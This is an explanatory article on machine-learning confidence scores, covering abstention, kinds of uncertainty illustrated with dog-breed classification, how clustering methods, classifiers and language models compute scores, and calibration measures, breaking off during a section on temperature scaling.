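# Confidence scores in machine learning and the kinds of not knowing they leave out

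## Confidence scores, abstention and the meanings of "not knowing"

In machine learning, a confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to an output to indicate how far a user can rely on it. A program that sorts customers into groups may report a 0.93 probability that a given customer belongs to group 2. A program that reads X-rays may attach 0.71 to the word "fracture", and a language model can print a percentage next to its answer to a history question. People often accept the outputs with high scores and check the rest by hand or discard them. A low score then serves roughly the same purpose as "I don't know" in conversation. But people say "I don't know" in quite different situations, and what they ought to do next depends on the situation.

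### Groups, lists and scores

Clustering is the task of finding groups in unlabelled data. Given ten thousand photographs of dogs without captions, a clustering program compares them and puts similar ones together. It numbers the groups but does not name them, and the groups may not match breeds. They may instead follow coat colour, or separate dogs on grass from dogs on sofas. An assignment probability is the probability such a model gives that a photograph belongs to a particular group.

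A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list for every new case. To build one, people label examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of systems that can decline to answer, Schuster (2024) uses the example of classifying the breed of dog in a photograph as husky, Labrador, dachshund or retriever.

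Both sorts of program can produce a list of numbers for each case. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the same command returns a probability for every class or cluster, and the probabilities for each case should add up to 1. For Schuster's four breeds and a clear picture of a husky, the list might be husky 0.90, Labrador 0.05, retriever 0.03 and dachshund 0.02. The program outputs "husky", and the 0.90 usually serves as the confidence score. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the largest number on the list as a common choice of confidence score.

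The scores cover only the available answers and must sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads handwritten postal codes and scores each of the ten digits. If somebody has squashed a bug on the page, the ten scores still sum to 1, because the list has no entry for "none of the above". Some clustering methods can leave a case outside every group, and scikit-learn's convention is to label such cases −1. A sum of 1 also doesn't guarantee calibration, which would mean, for example, that answers scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten.

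### Declining to answer

An abstention is an output that gives none of the available answers. It may be the words "I don't know", a blank, or a note sending the case to a specialist. Systems that abstain based on confidence scores usually follow a threshold rule, giving the top answer if its score reaches a set level and abstaining otherwise. With the level at 0.80, the system answers for the husky above but abstains on a photograph whose best score is 0.55. The people who run the system must weigh wrong answers against missing ones when they choose the level.

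The appeal of abstention is clear in medicine. Ruggieri and Pugnana compare an abstaining system to a doctor with contradictory test results, who may withhold a diagnosis and order more tests. Schuster cites proposals for abstaining systems to detect cancer, COVID-19 and liver disease, and for uses outside medicine such as spam filtering. People can also use abstentions to find the cases where better information would be worth having.

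Engineers can also build abstaining systems in other ways. They can add a check that rejects any input too unlike the training data before the classifier computes a score. They can also label some of the training pictures "abstain" (blurred ones, say, or pictures of cats), so that the program learns abstention as one more answer. The threshold rule in its simplest form uses neither method, so whether the system abstains depends only on the confidence score.

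### Five ways of not knowing a dog's breed

In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) describes a hypothetical website where people upload pictures of their pets and a classifier names the breed. The example is useful because most readers can imagine doing the classifier's job and ask when they would hesitate.

Some photographs fit two breeds equally well. Schuster describes a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat colour of a Labrador. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), a study of image classifiers' mistakes, puts the Eskimo dog, the malamute and the Siberian husky in a single group. An experienced breeder with a poor photograph of one of these might narrow it down to two candidates but be unable to choose between them. Such cases are common among dogs. *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*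 (2025) measured the distances between categories in several image collections and found the smallest in a set of 120 dog breeds and a set of 102 aircraft types. On a smaller collection of pets, the paper's own model recognised most breeds correctly, but its accuracy for the Staffordshire bull terrier was only 58%.

Or the website's owners may have collected very few pictures of dogs like this one. The Laekenois is a rough-coated Belgian herding dog, the rarest of four closely related types according to the American Kennel Club. A training set might easily hold three photographs of it and several thousand of Labradors. The program's output for a fourth Laekenois would rest largely on those three. A person who had seen only three might well guess right, but would probably mention how few they had seen. Sometimes the photograph is unusual rather than the dog. Schuster imagines a program whose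 training pictures all show dogs in summer, and which is then given a picture of a dog in snow. The breed is on the program's list and its training set has plenty of pictures of it, but none in snow.

If you train a model on dog breeds, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *What my deep model doesn't know*, "someone will try to classify a cat". A person looking at the uploaded picture can easily see that it shows a cat, but can't correctly answer the website's question about which breed of dog it shows, because every available answer is false. Gal suggests that the program might still return a breed, but add that the picture lies outside the data from which it learned.

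A fourth possibility is that the picture clearly shows a dog, but the list of breeds divides dogs badly. Such a list works best if each dog belongs to one breed, and many do not. Genetic tests of 919 dogs in two American shelters identified only 4.9% as belonging to a single breed. *The role of breed and personality descriptions in influencing perceptions* cites this result and notes that shelters typically give each dog a breed label anyway. Gunter and colleagues (2018), in *A canine identity crisis*, compared shelter staff's labels with DNA results for 384 dogs. The staff's main breed matched the most prevalent one in the dog's ancestry 56.7% of the time, and staff named both the first and second breeds correctly for 10.4%. Part of the problem is that the form has a box for "breed", and no entry fully describes a dog with five or six breeds among its great-grandparents.

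A list of categories can also contain answers that overlap. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs widely used to train and test classifiers, has 1,000 categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) identifies 151 categories with problems such as overlap, where one category contains another or two are near synonyms. For instance, "laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate categories, but the names mean nearly the same thing, so looking more closely at the machine would not help anyone choose between them. When Kisel and colleagues ran a classifier on the photographs labelled "laptop", it classified 36% as laptops and 45% as notebooks.

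A coarser list of categories sometimes works better. *Breed Group Effects on Complaints about Canine Welfare* reports that members of the public and animal-welfare inspectors in Queensland agreed about a dog's breed in only 23.2% of cases. Agreement rose to 77.8% when broad groups such as working dogs and gundogs replaced breeds. Clustering has a similar problem, because many programs need to be told how many groups to find. A program told to find five will return five, whether or not the data contain five groups.

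Last, people may disagree about what counts as a breed. The American Kennel Club treats the Belgian herding dogs as four breeds, one of which is the Malinois, a short-coated dog popular with police forces. The FCI, the international federation of kennel clubs, treats the Malinois as a variety of a single breed, the Belgian Shepherd Dog. Two judges, one from each organisation, could look at the same excellent photograph, agree about the dog's parents and every visible feature, and still write down different breeds. Both lists are usable and lack the defect of a list with both "laptop" and "notebook", but the judges disagree about which list should determine the answer.

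A blurred picture of a Laekenois cross in the snow would present most of these difficulties at once, but they call for different remedies. Another photograph from a better angle may separate the malamute from the husky. The site owners can find more pictures of the Laekenois. The person with the cat needs to know that the site handles only dogs. For the mongrel, somebody should revise the list of breeds, perhaps to allow several per dog. For the Malinois, somebody has to decide whose register to follow, or report both answers. The threshold rule uses a single number in all five situations, and the question is which of them that number can reflect.

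### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have long known that there are different kinds of uncertainty, and they use two pairs of terms to distinguish them. One pair describes the individual case. Schuster, following earlier work on abstention, separates ambiguity, where more than one answer is likely, from outliers, which are cases too unlike the data used to build the model. Detecting an outlier requires only the training pictures, because their labels don't affect whether a new picture resembles them. Ambiguity arises when dogs with different labels look alike, so detecting it requires the labels as well.

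The other pair is more general and concerns the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much anyone learned about the process, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with learning. For example, a person who knows no Swahili cannot say whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary.

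Both examples come from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), who chose them to differ only in the source of the uncertainty. The possible answers in each are heads or tails, and a person might be equally unsure of both. The terms' origins reflect this contrast; Gal traces "aleatoric" to the Latin for a dice player and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge.

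The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. A program that sees only a photograph of a dog may be unable to tell whether it is a malamute or a husky, however many labelled photographs it learns from, and that uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the program is also given the dog's weight, the uncertainty may vanish. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two terms depend on the setting, and that changing what the program measures can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Gal avoids calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" for much the same reason, because a more precise instrument can reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual account contains contradictions and needs replacing. The two words are still convenient as rough labels, and most of the literature uses them.

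The Laekenois is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, since more photographs would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also classify abstention on outliers as epistemic, because the model lacks information about such cases. This fits the dog in the snow very well but the cat less well, because no number of additional dog photographs would add "cat" to the list of labels.

The mongrel and the Malinois are even harder to place. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define both kinds of uncertainty within a fixed setting that includes the set of possible answers, but with these two dogs that set is itself in doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman do consider a change to the set, using the example of a coin toss under a new rule that adds a third outcome, an invalid toss. They write that if one cannot exclude such surprises, even assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, "if not impossible".

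## How clustering methods, classifiers and language models compute a score

An example with a single measurement shows where an assignment probability comes from. Suppose a clustering program receives only each dog's coat length, without labels, rescaled so that short-coated dogs average 0 and long-coated dogs average 4. The two groups are equally large, and within each group the lengths follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the dogs lie within 1 of their group's average. The program has to score a dog that measures 3.

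### Mixture models and Bayes' rule

A mixture model describes each group with a component density, a curve whose height at x shows how common the value x is among members of that group. It also gives each group a mixing weight, which is the group's share of the whole population. Flynt and Dean (2017), in *Growth Mixture Modeling with Measurement Selection*, write the density of the whole population as a weighted sum of the groups' densities. With two groups the sum is

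f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)

where the mixing weights π₁ and π₂ add up to 1. In the dog example both weights are ½, and f₁ and f₂ are bell curves centred on 0 and 4.

To score a particular dog, the program applies Bayes' rule, which divides one group's contribution to the sum by the total:

P(group 2 | x) = π₂f₂(x) / [π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)]

At x = 3 the short-coated curve has a height of 0.0044, because 3 is three standard deviations from its centre. The long-coated curve has a height of 0.2420. The weights are equal and cancel, which leaves 0.2420 / (0.0044 + 0.2420), or 0.98. For these two groups the whole expression simplifies to

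P(group 2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 8)))

The formula gives 0.5 at x = 2, halfway between the centres, and 0.88 at x = 2.5. At x = 3, one standard deviation from the midpoint, it gives 0.98.

The mixing weights matter more than this example suggests. *Robust model-based clustering via mixtures of multivariate pseudo-Voigt distributions* (Dehkordi, Andrews and Jirasek, 2026) describes a mixing weight as the probability of belonging to a group before anyone looks at the measurement. If nine dogs in ten were short-coated, the dog at 3 would get 0.86 for the long-coated group instead of 0.98, even with both curves unchanged.

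The score also depends on the assumed shape of the groups. A Gaussian curve drops very quickly away from its centre, so a few extreme values in real data can distort its estimated width. The tails of a Cauchy distribution fall much more slowly, so Dehkordi and colleagues build each cluster from a blend of the two. If both groups of dogs followed pure Cauchy curves with a scale of 1, the dog at 3 would get only 0.83, even though its coat and its distance from each centre would be the same.

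So far the centres, widths and weights have been given, but in practice the program has to estimate them from unlabelled data, usually by expectation-maximisation. This procedure starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the program uses Bayes' rule and its current guess to compute an assignment probability for every data point. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates each group's centre, width and weight from all the points, counting each one in proportion to its assignment probability.

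For example, six dogs might measure −1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and a program might start with centres at 1 and 3. To keep the arithmetic short, the standard deviations are fixed at 1 and the group weights at ½. The first expectation step gives the dog at 1 a probability of 0.12 of belonging to the second group and the dog at 3 a probability of 0.88. The program then averages the measurements for each group, weighting each dog by its probability of belonging to that group, which moves the centres to 0.11 and 3.89. A second round moves them to 0.02 and 3.98.

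No round can lower the likelihood, which is the probability density of the whole dataset under the fitted model, and the program stops when the gains become negligible. A bad starting guess may lead to a mediocre solution, so people usually run the program several times from different starting guesses. They also have to choose the number of groups. Flynt and Dean fit models with different numbers of groups and compare them on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

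An assignment probability of 0.98 therefore means that 98% of the dogs that measure 3 are long-coated, if dogs really come from these two groups, in these proportions and with these distributions of measurements.

### Other scores for the same dog

Mixture models are the most common method of soft clustering, which gives each point a list of numbers instead of one label. Chen, Genovese and Wasserman (2014), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Mode Clustering*, produce such a list without assuming bell curves. They find the peaks of the data's density and then consider a random walk that starts at the point and hops between data points, with short hops more likely than long ones. The point's score for a cluster is the probability that the walk reaches that cluster's peak before any other. The scores add up to 1 and are genuine probabilities, but of events in an imaginary walk.

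Fuzzy c-means, an older and still popular method, uses only distances to the centres. If dₖ is the distance from the point to centre k, its membership in cluster k is

uₖ(x) = 1 / Σⱼ (dₖ/dⱼ)^(2/(m−1))

where the sum runs over all the clusters. The user chooses m, called the fuzzifier, which must be greater than 1 and is often 2. The dog at 3 is at distance 1 from the long-coated centre and distance 3 from the short-coated one. With m = 2 the exponent is 2, and its long-coated membership is 1 / (1/9 + 1), or 0.90. With m = 1.5 it would be 0.99, and with m = 3 it would be 0.75. The program finds the centres much as expectation-maximisation does, by alternating between memberships and weighted averages. But the fuzzifier is a setting and the data do not determine it, so a user can make every membership more or less decisive by changing m. Many writers treat the result as a degree of belonging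 and not as a probability at all.

HDBSCAN, a method that looks for crowded regions, computes a score called membership strength. It first stretches the distances around isolated points, so that a chance neighbour does not hold them in a group. In effect, it then joins every pair of points that lie within a distance limit of each other and gradually lowers the limit. As the limit shrinks, one large connected group breaks into smaller ones, and stray points drop off their edges. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of limits and labels the points that belong to none of them as noise.

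A point's strength is the limit at which the last members of its group separate, divided by the limit at which the point drops off. If the last members stay together down to 0.45 and a given point drops off at 0.50, its strength is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. Points in the densest part of a cluster get 1 and noise gets 0. The calculation doesn't include other clusters, so the strength mostly reflects how dense the data are around the point compared with the core of its own cluster. With a very large sample of dogs, the strength at x = 3 would be about 0.62, because the data there are 62% as dense as at the long-coated centre.

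A fourth approach is to cluster the data many times and check whether a point stays in the same group. Semoglou and Pavlopoulos (2026) built a score called CAKE on this idea in *Assigning Confidence*. They mostly used k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing. Because k-means starts from random centres, different runs can produce different groups.

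The first component of CAKE is stability, c, the fraction of all pairs of runs in which a point lands in the same cluster. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 1" in one run may be "cluster 3" in the next. Before computing c, the program matches up the labels so that two runs agree as far as possible. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. If a point falls in one cluster 15 times and in another 5 times, it is in the same cluster in 115 of those pairs, so c is 0.61.

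The second ingredient is how well the point fits its cluster geometrically, and it starts from a standard measure called the silhouette:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to those of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is close to 1 when a is much smaller than b, and negative when the other cluster is closer. To get S, CAKE takes the mean silhouette over all the runs, subtracts the standard deviation to penalise a fit that varies between runs, and replaces negative results with 0. The final score is either the product c × S or the harmonic mean 2cS / (c + S), and both are low if either c or S is low.

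Semoglou and Pavlopoulos combine stability and fit because a point can score well on one and poorly on the other. A point far from every cluster may join the same one in every run because no other cluster is closer, which gives it perfect stability but poor fit. A point near a boundary may fit reasonably well in each run yet keep switching clusters.

They tested CAKE on seven artificial and eight real datasets with known groups, and measured how well it identified the points that the clustering had put in the right group. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. The harmonic-mean version of CAKE had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.93, and beat two scores based on agreement alone on 14 of the 15 datasets. The exception was a set of clothing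 images, where agreement between runs on random subsamples reached 0.74 and CAKE reached 0.70.

On an artificial dataset with three equal bell-shaped groups, agreement across runs had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, while CAKE had 0.93. Comparing runs reveals only the mistakes that vary between them. Here the runs ended in nearly the same place each time, so a point on the wrong side of a boundary was on the wrong side in almost every run.

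Discarding low-scoring points also improved accuracy, though how much depended on the data. Semoglou and Pavlopoulos kept the 70% of points with the highest scores and clustered those again. For digits written with an electronic pen, accuracy rose from 67% to 81%, compared with 71% for a random 70% of the points. For handwriting-like letters in 26 groups, it rose only from 28% to 34%, because the initial clustering was poor and ranking its assignments could do little to improve it. Semoglou and Pavlopoulos leave calibrating the scores to future work.

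If all the runs agree, the dog at 3 would get a CAKE score of 0.67 from the product and 0.80 from the harmonic mean. These scores use distances to the two centres, a shortcut that Semoglou and Pavlopoulos recommend for large collections. The table gives the scores for two dogs under each method, and the range of measurements that would pass a threshold of 0.90 for the long-coated group.

| Method | Dog at 2.5 | Dog at 3 | Measurements scoring at least 0.90 |
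|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 0.88 | 0.98 | everything above 2.55 |
| Fuzzy c-means (fuzzifier 2) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 3 to 6 |
| HDBSCAN (very large sample) | 0.37 | 0.62 | about 3.5 to 4.5 |
| CAKE (product, all runs agreeing) | 0.40 | 0.67 | about 3.6 to 4.4 |

A system that gave an answer only when the score was 0.90 or above would accept about 93% of the long-coated dogs with the mixture model, 82% with fuzzy c-means, and roughly a third with HDBSCAN or CAKE. All four methods score from 0 to 1, but the scores measure different things. A 0.90 is a share of the dogs at that spot in the mixture model, a comparison of squared distances in fuzzy c-means, a relative density in HDBSCAN, and a blend of repeatability and fit in CAKE. Keeping the same threshold after changing the clustering method therefore changes the rule for accepting a dog.

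Google Cloud's software for grouping records about the same entity gives each record a confidence score based on its distance from the clusters and how spread out they are. A record equally far from two similar clusters gets 0.5, and one equally far from three gets 0.33. If only one cluster exists, every record in it gets 1, whatever its distance. Google Cloud rounds the scores in steps of 0.1 and advises users not to rely on the exact values.

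### From clusters to classifiers

If somebody labels the dogs as short-coated or long-coated, a program can learn to tell them apart without estimating any bell curves. A logistic classifier multiplies the measurement by a weight w, adds an offset b, and converts the result into a probability:

P(long-coated | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

With w = 4 and b = −8, this is exactly the formula from the mixture model. Training starts from other values and adjusts them to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each dog is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. This is 0.02 for a probability of 0.98 and 3.9 for a probability of 0.02, so confident mistakes get large penalties. With enough labelled dogs from the two groups, w and b would settle close to 4 and −8.

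The two programs would then give every dog the same score, but only the mixture model contains an estimate of how common each measurement is. That estimate could show that a coat length of 15 hardly ever occurs. The logistic classifier contains only a dividing point and a steepness, and its score keeps rising towards 1 however large x gets.

For more than two answers, classifiers use a generalisation called softmax. The program computes a raw score z for each answer, which can be any number, positive or negative. It then raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

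pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For two answers with raw scores of 0 and 4x − 8, softmax reduces to the logistic formula. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the logarithm of πₖfₖ(x) as the raw score for group k. In an image classifier, the raw scores come from a neural network, which may contain millions of adjustable weights in place of w and b, but the last step is still softmax. The breed probabilities for the husky photograph (0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02) could come from raw scores of 3.81 for husky, 0.92 for Labrador, 0.41 for retriever and 0 for dachshund.

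Softmax uses only the differences between raw scores, so adding 10 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. A photograph with weak evidence for every breed can get the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for every breed, provided the gaps between the scores are equal. Doubling all four raw scores keeps husky in first place but raises its probability from 0.90 to 0.995. Two classifiers can therefore choose the same breed for every photograph and still give it very different probabilities.

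### Four kinds of score for a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. So a language model is a classifier that runs once for each token it writes, and the simplest confidence score uses the probabilities it has already computed.

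For a multiple-choice question, a language model's confidence score can be the probability of the token "B" when the model answers B. For longer answers, the token probabilities have to be combined. Multiplying them penalises length, since every extra token shrinks the product. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which compares ways of scoring the same answer, uses the geometric mean instead. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

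Token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, and a fact usually has many wordings. A model may put almost all its probability on one answer but divide it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, can also make token probabilities less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared scores on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models that anyone can download. Instruction-tuned models often put almost all their probability on one option whether or not it was right. Mistral's instruction-tuned models mostly did not, and neither did the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weigh several options in writing before they answer.

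The second kind of score is stated confidence, which the user gets by asking the model for it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sends each answer back to the model that wrote it with the instruction "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and a program extracts the number from the reply. This works with any model, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the calculation ensures that answers given "90%" are correct 90% of the time. Müller and colleagues found that models repeatedly gave the same few high values.

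Extracting the number can go wrong too. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. The first version of the study reported an AUROC of 0.53, close to useless, for one of them, GPT-oss-120B. But the extraction program had found no number for 980 of the 1,500 questions and had filled in 50. On the 518 usable responses, the model's AUROC was 0.80.

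A third kind of score estimates whether a given answer is correct. One version needs no extra training. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two words:

score = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.80. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also tries asking the question several times and counting how often the reply is "True".

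In the trained version, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and record the numbers inside the network while it answers. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from those numbers. The probe can be as simple as the logistic classifier for coats, with thousands of measurements instead of one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes on three small models and obtained an AUROC of 0.76 for GPT-2, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.88 for Llama-1B. Measures computed from the same internal numbers without the marks scored no higher than 0.62. The marks evidently help a lot, but producing them takes work, because somebody must supply correct answers to questions resembling those the system will face.

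### Agreement and semantic entropy

The fourth kind of score also uses clustering. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how far the answers agree. Because different wordings can express the same answer, a program first has to group the responses by meaning. It typically uses a second model to test whether each of two responses implies the other, and puts them in the same group if so.

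Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that most uncertainty scores for language models are clustering in disguise, give the formula as

U = −Σᵢ p(Cᵢ) log p(Cᵢ)

where p(Cᵢ) is the probability of the i-th group of answers. In the simplest version it is that group's share of the responses. Suppose ten responses to a question about Australia's capital contain seven that mean Canberra, two that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. With natural logarithms the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. High entropy means low confidence, so anyone who wants a score between 0 and 1 has to convert it, for instance with a function that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy grows. A cruder alternative is to skip the entropy and report the share of the largest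 group, here 0.7.

Errors in the grouping distort the score. If the second model treats "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" as different answers and splits the seven responses into groups of four and three, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, although the language model's answers have not changed. Some methods avoid a yes-or-no decision about whether two responses match by computing degrees of similarity between all pairs of responses and using these to estimate an effective number of distinct meanings. Chen, Da and colleagues note that this is also a standard clustering technique.

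Their main objection is that agreement shows only that a model is consistent. Their conference slides describe a model that answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia. The answer is wrong, but the model's semantic entropy is 0, the most confident value possible. Agreement scores failed to detect the stable errors of k-means in the same way.

The objection is sound for errors of this type, but Chen, Da and colleagues go further and describe current methods as "fundamentally blind to factual reality". That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, in which one of four scores, the share of ten responses that agreed, followed actual accuracy closely. Models evidently repeat true answers more reliably than false ones on most of these questions, though there is no guarantee that they will on the next. The claim that everything is clustering is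 also stronger for some scores than for others. Semantic entropy literally sorts responses into clusters. For the true-or-false score, Chen, Da and colleagues rely on a plot in which the network's internal states for high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate clouds, and they acknowledge that the mechanism is different.

A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more for choosing a score. It compared the 10% of cases in a set of science questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap between the lists for semantic entropy and the true-or-false score was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two lists of 100 questions with that overlap share about 15, while two lists chosen at random would share about 10. Unlike the scores for clusters, which differed in how much confidence they gave the dog at 3, these two differed in which questions they rated most uncertain.

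### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A useful score should at least be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and AUROC measures this for language models as it did for clusters. Cacioli tested stated confidence in March and April 2026 and found AUROC values from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. If someone picked one right and one wrong answer at random from Claude Opus 4.6, the right answer would have the higher stated confidence about four times in five.

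The subject of the question made a difference. The average AUROC across the 33 models was 0.75 for applied and professional subjects, and about 0.66 for natural science and for formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall figure of 0.71, which concealed 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49, no better than chance, on natural science. (Cacioli warns that most such profiles of individual models are unreliable, because strong models make few mistakes to learn from, but in this case the gap was too large to be sampling noise.)

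A model's AUROC can rise without the model getting better at flagging its errors. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 70. On the few questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Its AUROC was higher mainly because it made fewer confident errors. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, reported lower confidence than Opus 4.1 on the questions that both models got wrong, with an average of 81 against 89.

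How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their scores on that test were uncorrelated with how well their stated percentages worked. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the reasoning models it studied, stated confidence depended mostly on whether the model would commit to its answer, and less on whether the answer was right. Commitment and correctness were related, but every model abstained only 5 to 26 percentage points more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a token-based score in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because a model that reasons at length has often resolved its uncertainty before it writes the answer token.

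In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a model that generates no text. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that it takes in unstructured information and returns "typed probabilistic decisions". The user supplies a question with a fixed set of options, and Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option, as a classifier would. Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", but this means only that its output always fits the required format, and Jev can still choose the wrong option.

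Other companies offer similar products, and *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these decision models on 1,273 questions. The AUROC of their probabilities ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, which compares well with stated confidence, though the questions were different. A given probability still meant different things in different products. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, Jev got 1.7% wrong and a model called Solar Decide Flash got 12.8% wrong. Kev 4B was the least accurate model, with only 68% of all the questions correct, but it gave few answers a probability of 0.90 or more and got only 3% of those wrong, a lower rate than Solar Decide Flash's.

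Some of the probabilities also changed when Freyer and colleagues repeated the test. Jev chose the same option in all three runs for 98% of the questions, but the probability assigned to it stayed exactly the same for only 45%. Most of the changes were small, but they would matter if an answer scored 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next and the hospital's threshold was 0.90.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a good AUROC even when its scores are all too high or too low. Halving every score, for example, would not change the AUROC. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.81 on a set of rheumatology questions, as good as the best stated confidence in Cacioli's study. But its probabilities were far too high, with an average gap of 33 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

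## What calibration shows and what it leaves open

Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked its answers well, but its probabilities were far too high, which is a failure of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right, whatever the value of p. In symbols,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Rudner and Toner use the example of a program that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. If the program is calibrated, disease is present in half of the scans it gives a 50% chance of disease, and in 80% of the scans it gives an 80% chance. These numbers help a doctor even when they are low. A scan with a 30% chance of disease calls for more tests than one with a 0.1% chance, although "healthy" is the more likely answer for both.

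### Measuring calibration

Few answers have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

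ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ/n is the fraction of all answers that fall in bin i, aᵢ is the fraction of answers in that bin that are right, and cᵢ is their average confidence.

Suppose a program gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The absolute value in the formula stops opposite errors from cancelling. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 had been right, average confidence and overall accuracy would both have been 0.75, but the ECE would have been 0.1.

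Errors can still cancel inside a bin. If answers scored 0.81 are right 89% of the time and equally many scored 0.89 are right 81% of the time, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 shows no gap. Bins with few answers can show a gap even when the program is perfectly calibrated. If such a program scores ten answers at 0.9, the gap will average about 0.07 by chance. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers and the choice of bins.

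### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to poor calibration in neural networks. It found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. The logarithmic penalty used in training partly explains this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the penalty further by raising the network's confidence. That confidence carries over to new pictures, on which the network makes more mistakes.

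Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single positive number T before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

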